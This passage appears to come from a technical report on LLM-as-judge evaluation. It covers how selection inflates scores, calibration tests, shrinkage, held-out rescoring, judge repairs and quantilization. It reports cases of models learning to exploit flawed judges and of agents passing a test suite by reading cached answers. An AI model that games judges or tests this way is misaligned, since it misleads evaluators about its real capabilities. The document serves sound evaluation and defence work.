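Removing a suspicious feature can also show that much of a gain is real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* removed memorised answer-key content from its best prompt and tested the cleaned version on 100 held-out tasks. The starting prompt scored 0.684, the cleaned prompt 0.731 and the full prompt 0.767, so about 57% of the gain remained without the memorised content. The difference between the cleaned and full prompts was not statistically significant.

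### The calibration test

The calibration test compares the true values of the top-scoring results with the values expected if the judge's only errors were noise. Experts grade a random sample of outputs, and the evaluator fits a line that predicts true value from judge score. Experts then grade the top-scoring results too. In best-of-n with noise only, the true values of these results should match the line's predictions on average.

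In the running example, the fitted line is the earlier formula for expected true value, $40 + 0.64\,(S-40)$. It predicts 60.7 for the noise-only winner, and experts also find 60.7. At a score of 95 it predicts 75, but experts find 30. If noise were the only source of error, true values at a given score would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a result 45 points below the line is more than nine standard deviations away. With 200 random outputs graded, the line's standard error at a score of 95 is only about 2 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

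The line is an extrapolation, though. The highest score among 200 random outputs is usually about 67, so the sample contains no direct evidence about outputs that score 95. A small shortfall at 95 could occur because the relationship is slightly curved instead of straight.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applied a test of this kind to whole configurations instead of search winners. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5's grades served as the true values for answers to 4,961 user prompts. Landesberg and Narayan fitted the relationship between the judge's scores and GPT-5's grades on one model's answers, then checked whether the average prediction error was zero for four other configurations. It was close to zero for the same model run again, the same model with a different system prompt, and a larger model. The fourth configuration gave deliberately poor and confusing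 answers, and their predicted grades were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They recommend 50 to 200 trusted grades for each configuration. They also warn that errors in opposite directions can cancel, so an average error of zero doesn't rule out errors among the highest scores. To catch these, they suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately. The top of the range matters most for search winners, so the evaluator should grade the winners directly. In their experiment, the test would also have missed an error that GPT-5 shared with the judge.

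The random sample must not include outputs used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to adjust its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A line fitted to the 15 cases would have made the judge look much more reliable than it was.

Failing the calibration test shows that ordinary noise can't account for the result, but it doesn't prove there is an exploit. The misfiring judge from the earlier example also fails, because the outputs it scores 95 are worth only 40 on average. Regrading distinguishes misfires from exploits, because a misfire rarely happens twice on the same output. In best-of-n, an average true value below that of unselected outputs would also rule out independent noise, but the calibration test can detect an exploit before true value falls that far.

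### Measuring reliability in the pool that the search used

The calibration line has to be fitted to the same kind of pool that the winners came from. A judge may be good at telling easy tasks from hard ones but poor at choosing between answers to one task. Data from many tasks reflect both abilities, but a search over answers to one task depends only on the judge's ability to choose between them.

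In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores supplied with the data was 0.47 across all the answers, but only 0.27 once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help choose between answers to the same prompt.

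Picking the judge's favourite answer instead of a random one gave 21.0% of the improvement that always picking the best answer would have given. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

If the judge's errors are independent of true value, reliability is the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and true value. The overall correlation of 0.47 then implies a reliability of 0.22, but the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 implies only 0.07. An evaluator who used the overall figure to compare responses to the same prompt would expect 22% of the winner's lead to be real, when only about 7% is.

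The mistake can be much larger with a better judge. Suppose the running example covers many tasks whose average true values have a variance of 300, and the judge tracks those averages perfectly. Reliability across all tasks is then 364/400, or 0.91, but within each task it is still 0.64. For a winner that scores 32.4 points above its task's average, the overall reliability would predict 2.9 points of inflation instead of the 11.7 predicted by the within-task reliability.

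Easy comparisons have a similar effect. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain captured to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing between the original four answers.

Part of the gain was lost to ties rather than errors. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt ended in a tie. When Landesberg had the judge choose directly between two answers, the share of the gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But a stricter test that compared all four answers did worse than ordinary scoring, so direct comparison isn't a dependable remedy.

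In a smaller test, the overall correlation was also higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The gap may be larger when all the answers come from one model, as they often do in capability testing. In a pilot of that kind, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

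"Within the pool" means all the outputs the search compared, not only the winners. Scores among the top few are so close together that the correlation is low even for a good judge.

### How many results to check

Finding no exploits in a small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty about the exploit rate. By the discovery formula, if 9.5% of results contain an exploit, an audit of 30 independently sampled results has a 5% chance of finding none. Ruling out exploit rates above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean results.

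An evaluator is much more likely to find exploits among search winners than among random outputs. Thirty random outputs have only a 3% chance of including an exploit that occurs in 1 output in 1,000, but the winners of three separate searches over 1,000 outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one. Random outputs are still needed for the fitted line. Finding no exploits among winners at n = 1,000 is little evidence that a search over 10,000 would also avoid them.

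Small exploits are harder to detect than rare ones. Suppose a judge's slight bias toward long answers adds 5 points to every winner's score. With perfect expert grades and a well-estimated line, the evaluator needs about 8 independent winners for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the bias adds only 2 points, the evaluator needs about 45. Errors in the experts' grades would raise both numbers.

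### Matching the pattern to a cause

Noise and exploits often occur together. Suppose an adaptive search has given every candidate in the running example a feature that earns 20 undeserved points. The top-scoring of 1,000 candidates then gets 92.4 from the judge, 85.9 when regraded, and 60.7 from experts, although the original line predicts an expert score of 73.5. Fresh outputs from the same configuration average 60 with the judge and 40 with experts. The 20-point gap on fresh outputs measures the exploit, and the 6.5-point fall on regrading measures per-call noise. The remaining 5.2 points of the winner's inflation come from one-off persistent error.

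The table lists this case with the others. The numbers in brackets are the original score, the regraded score and the expert grade. "The line" is the calibration line.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score falls on regrading, and experts agree with the new score | Per-call noise |
| The score falls partly on regrading and further with experts, who place it near the line (72.4, 65.9, 60.7) | Per-call noise and one-off persistent error |
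| The score holds on regrading, experts place it near the line, and any rewording lowers it (72.4, 72.4, 60.7) | One-off persistent error |
| The score collapses on regrading, and experts find average quality (95, 40, 40) | A misfire or other heavy-tailed per-call noise |
| The score holds on regrading, experts place it far below the line, and it falls only when an edit removes a shared feature (95, 95, 30) | An exploit |
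| As in the row above, but a second judge also gives a high score | An exploit that works on both judges |
| The score falls slightly on regrading, experts place it well below the line, and the judge also overrates fresh outputs (92.4, 85.9, 60.7) | An exploit combined with noise |
| The score holds on regrading and experts place it far below the line, but nobody finds a shared feature | Unclear: an unidentified exploit or a rare, large persistent error |
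| The judge overrates every score band by the same amount, including random outputs | Constant bias |
| The score holds on regrading, and experts confirm it (95, 95, 95) | A real success |

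## What should be done about the score once the cause is known?

Whatever the cause, the evaluator should first subtract any constant bias measured at n = 1. If the cause is noise, the top-scoring output is still the best choice and only its score needs correcting. If the cause is an exploit, the top-scoring output is a bad choice, so the evaluator has to change the judge or the search.

### Shrinking the score toward the mean

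Shrinkage replaces the winner's score with the average true value of outputs that get that score. If the noise is normal, the evaluator keeps only the reliable share of the winner's lead. In the running example, the evaluator should report 60.7 instead of 72.4, with a 95% range of about 51 to 70.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the general method, a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with prior knowledge of typical true values and typical errors. In one of their examples, this leads to a better choice of output as well as a better estimate of its value. True values are normal with a variance of 1, and the measurement is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. If the mean is 0, a score of 9.5 almost certainly means a true value of −0.5, because the alternative, 19.5, is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, a score of −8 means a true value of 2, so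 the output with the lower score is better.

They also warn that a Bayes estimate is often too hard to compute, and that it can be trusted only if its assumptions allow for what is actually happening. For example, when the judge that misfires once in 1,000 gradings gives a score of 95, the straight-line formula shrinks it to 75, but the outputs that receive a misfire are worth only 40 on average.

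### Averaging repeated grades

Averaging several grades of each output reduces per-call noise before the search picks a winner. With ten grades per output, the variance of per-call noise in the running example falls from 20 to 2, and the variance of the scores falls from 100 to 82. For n = 1,000, the expected inflation is then

$$\frac{16+2}{82}\times\sqrt{82}\times 3.241 \approx 6.4$$

points, down from 11.7. Most of what remains comes from persistent error, and even unlimited regrading would leave 5.8 points. An exploit that scores 95 every time also averages 95 over ten grades, so its 65 points of inflation don't change.

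The table compares averaging with other ways to use the judge when the only errors are noise.

| Method | Judge calls | Reported score | True value | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, one grade each | 1,000 | 72.4 | 60.7 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 outputs, ten grades each | 10,000 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 outputs, one grade each, then 20 new grades for the winner | 1,020 | 65.9 | 60.7 | 5.2 |
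| 10,000 outputs, one grade each | 10,000 | 78.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

If only the reported number matters, regrading the winner takes far fewer calls than averaging throughout, and it leaves slightly less inflation because the new grades played no part in choosing the winner. But averaging throughout finds a better output. Using the same 10,000 calls to grade more outputs finds a better one still, but leaves more inflation to correct. It also makes the search almost certain to find an exploit that occurs in 1 output in 1,000, compared with a 63% chance with 1,000 outputs.

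How much averaging repeated grades helps depends on how much of a real judge's error changes between gradings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single score out of 10 had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points from per-call noise alone. Averaging ten independent grades would reduce that to about 0.4 points. Averaging would not remove the larger, systematic differences that *MÖVE* found between judges.

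Averaging is also a poor defence against misfires. One misfire of 95 among ten grades raises an ordinary output's average by about 5.5 points. The median of three grades is safer, because at least two of the three would have to misfire, which happens to about 3 outputs in a million.

### Scoring the winner on data not used in selection

Held-out scoring tests the winner on material that wasn't used to choose it. If the winner is a prompt or a configuration, the evaluator can test it on new tasks. If it is a single output, the evaluator can get a new grade from experts or from a judge that wasn't used in the search.

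Hu and Tang tested this correction on their self-improvement loops, where selection scores based on 16 items were 13 to 20 points too high. They compared several ways to estimate how much the instruction had improved after 19 generations, treating the gain on 300 other held-out items as the true gain. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection items, in which the true gain averaged 6.2 points. "Typical error" in the table means root-mean-square error.

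| Estimate of the gain | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own selection scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but partly because errors in different settings cancelled out. With greedy acceptance, the bias in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first accepted changes were large real improvements, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. Because the loops reused their items, some of the error moved all the candidates' scores together, and comparing candidates can't reveal that error.

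Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's nominal budget of 1,280. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, almost as much as the average gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

A small unbiased sample can give a less accurate score than a large, slightly biased one. When the loops used 256 items for selection, scores on those items had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for scores on the 64 unused items.

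Rescoring on new tasks removes only the inflation that comes from selecting a lucky score. It doesn't remove inflation from exploiting a flawed judge if the same judge grades the new tasks, as in Zhou's self-play experiment. When an exploit inflated the score, the held-out tasks need to be graded by a different, trusted check.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

Another way to try to prevent inflation is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with greedy acceptance, which accepts the best candidate whenever its measured gain is positive. The first rule required a statistically significant gain. The second required a candidate chosen on half the items to win on the other half too. The third used a threshold calibrated in a pilot study.

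None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and confirmation on the second half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, requiring significance lowered the result by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

The significance rule failed because it rejected so many real improvements. On TREC with the smaller model, it accepted only 2 changes across eight runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 22. Final inflation fell from 17.3 to 5.9 points, but the real gain also fell, from 13.7 to 6.3. Calibrated thresholds improved isolated decisions on fresh items, but over a whole run, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance cautious.

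Using 256 selection items instead of 16 raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. It made no clear difference on GSM8K. These results favour keeping the search separate from the reported score. The evaluator can let the search accept small measured gains, then estimate how good the result is using data the search has not seen.

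### Making the judge commit to an answer first

For exploits, the most direct remedy is to repair the judge. Zhou found a repair that worked on grade-school maths. After self-play, a judge told to solve each problem and reject answers when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted only a match as acceptance. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

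A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge solved about 93% of them, so the limit was about 0.07. The earlier rate of 0.719 was far higher, which suggests that seeing the model's answer had influenced the judge. Zhou attributes the improvement to the early commitment. But the new rule also replaced a judge's score with an exact match, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

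A stricter version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the model's answer, also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same. Scores also didn't inflate in three runs with a Gemma model, although one of those runs used a random seed that had produced no inflation with the ordinary judge either.

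The method depends on a judge that can solve the task. In the coding experiment, a judge picked the best of 16 programs. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 0.378 to 0.227. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637. The larger judge's gap on a single program fell to zero, so the method had removed its constant bias, but selecting from 16 programs still added about 23 percentage points to the gap.

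The method also works only when the judge can match a final answer exactly. Two good plans for making a toxin may have little in common, and a judge that can't write a working plan has no reliable answer of its own to compare it with. Zhou suggests having judges commit to grading criteria or runnable tests instead, but has not tested this.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

When a task has no exact answer, an evaluator may try to improve the grading instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, published in September 2026, describes six rounds of this with a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge was often too lenient. For example, it rated a service's robustness 4, although the service would eventually run out of memory and crash. A human expert rated it 1.

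| Round | Change | Exact agreement with reference scores | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

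The first four revisions made little difference or lowered agreement. The last kept the same grading criteria and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. Wahi argues that when a judge gives its score first, it writes the rationale to justify that score. Reversing the order prevents this, whereas the judge can ignore an instruction to be less lenient.

The evidence is narrow. The test set had only 54 code directories, so each one counted for 1.9 percentage points. The last round matched the reference on five more directories than the round before, but only three more than the original. Human experts had scored 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39. All the models came from one family, and each result came from a single run.

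The campaign also measured agreement on ordinary code, not resistance to a search for exploits. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some judges reasoned before scoring, but the models trained against them still learned to exploit them. Putting the rationale first is an easy change that may improve a judge, but this evidence doesn't show that it removes exploits.

### Limiting what the judge can decide

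If the judge remains unreliable, an evaluator can limit when its choice is used. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) let the judge's choice replace the most common answer to a factual question only if the judge's choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the common answer did not. If neither appeared, a newly derived answer that did could replace them. On 300 questions, this rule got 17.3% exactly right, compared with 15.7% for the judge alone and 15.3% for majority vote.

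The advantage over the judge alone was five questions, which was not statistically significant. On a separate set of 30 questions, the unrestricted judge scored 10 percentage points below majority vote, a difference of only three questions. Zhang and colleagues also report a gain on maths, but their maths rule used a newly derived and checked answer instead of the judge's choice, so that gain isn't evidence about restricting the judge.

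Majority vote is a poor default in a dangerous-capability test because a rare success would be outvoted. Mechanical checks work better where they exist. Wahi lets such checks reject a change even if the judge approves it, and plants test cases that no system could pass without cheating. The idea came from an accident in which agents that could read cached answers passed all 47 cases in a suite, including one with a faulty answer key. Without access to those answers, the same system passed 68.1%.

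### Restarting the search

Repairing the judge may not be enough, because the search has already used the old scores. After a best-of-n search, the evaluator can regrade the same outputs with the repaired judge, since the old scores didn't affect how the model generated them. If the repaired judge in the running example scores the exploits correctly, the top score will be about 72, from one of about 1,000 ordinary outputs, and the evaluator will still have to correct it for noise.

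After an adaptive search, the judge's flaw has shaped the candidates as well as their scores. In the earlier four-round example, 80 of the last 100 candidates carried the exploit. If the other 20 are ordinary outputs, a repaired judge's choice among them has an expected true value of 51.9, compared with 56 for its choice among 100 new outputs. The evaluator should therefore restart the search from candidates that predate the exploit or, in reinforcement learning, from a version of the model that had not yet learned it. The new search can find a different exploit, so its winners need the same checks as before.

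### Limiting optimisation pressure

Another option is to search less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of outputs instead of taking the highest score. Suppose the judge overrates outputs from a trusted source by at most $c$ points on average, counting underrated outputs as zero. In the worst case, all of this overrating falls on the top fraction, so the expected overestimate of the chosen output is at most

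$$\frac{c}{f}$$

In the exploit variant, exploits add 0.065 points to the average error. If the evaluator picks from the top 1%, they can add at most 0.065/0.01, or 6.5 points. They add the full 6.5 points here, because exploits make up a tenth of the top 1% and each is overrated by 65 points. The chosen output has an expected true value of 54.5, compared with 41.3 for best-of-1,000. Without an exploit, picking from the top 1% instead of using best-of-1,000 would lower the expected true value from 60.7 to 57.1.

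The bound is useful for rare, large errors but not for ordinary noise. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 6 points overrates outputs by 2.4 points on average, if the error on underrated outputs counts as zero. The bound for the top 1% would then be 240 points on a 100-point scale.

$c$ is also hard to know. Even if 299 random outputs contain no exploits, the exploit rate could be 1%. If each exploit adds 65 points, $c$ could be 0.65, and picking from the top 1% would give no protection. Demski and Garrabrant warn that making $f$ smaller may seem to improve results until the method suddenly fails.

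Quantilization is better suited to getting a good output to use than to finding the most a model can do. If the outputs that score 95 are real successes and occur once in 1,000, a random pick from the top 1% finds one 10% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

An evaluator who mistakes an exploit for noise will correct the score by too little. Shrinkage lowers a score of 95 to 75, but the output's true value is 30. The best of 1,000 outputs has an expected true value of only 65.9, so the corrected score still overstates what the search found. A larger search would improve the result if the errors were noise, but here it makes another exploit more likely.

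An evaluator who mistakes noise for an exploit will discard good outputs. The winner in the noise-only case has a true value of 60.7, which is better than about 99.5% of outputs, even though its score is 11.7 points too high. The evaluator may also make the judge too strict. In a coding test by Zhou, a Llama judge with strict instructions rejected every wrong program but accepted only 10% of the correct ones. With softer instructions, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones.

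Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%. A judge that recognises only 10% of successes would have a 22% chance of reporting at least one in those 50 attempts, so most evaluators using it would conclude that the model can't do the task.

When the evaluator identifies both noise and an exploit, the order of the corrections matters. In the earlier mixed case, an exploit had added 20 points to every candidate, and the winner scored 92.4. Subtracting the 20 points first gives 72.4, which the original calibration line then shrinks to the correct value of 60.7. Applying the line first gives 73.5, and subtracting 20 then gives 53.5, which is too low.

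An undetected exploit can also hide a real danger. Suppose the four-round search continues for ten rounds, and 1 in 500 of the candidates that don't use the exploit is a dangerous output that deserves and receives a score of 90. If no exploit existed, the search would generate 1,000 candidates and have an 86% chance of producing at least one dangerous output. The exploited search generates only 367 candidates that don't use the exploit, which lowers the chance to 52%. Once exploits scoring 95 fill all ten places, the search discards any dangerous output it produces. Experts who check only the winner will correctly find that it is harmless, but the model may still be dangerous.
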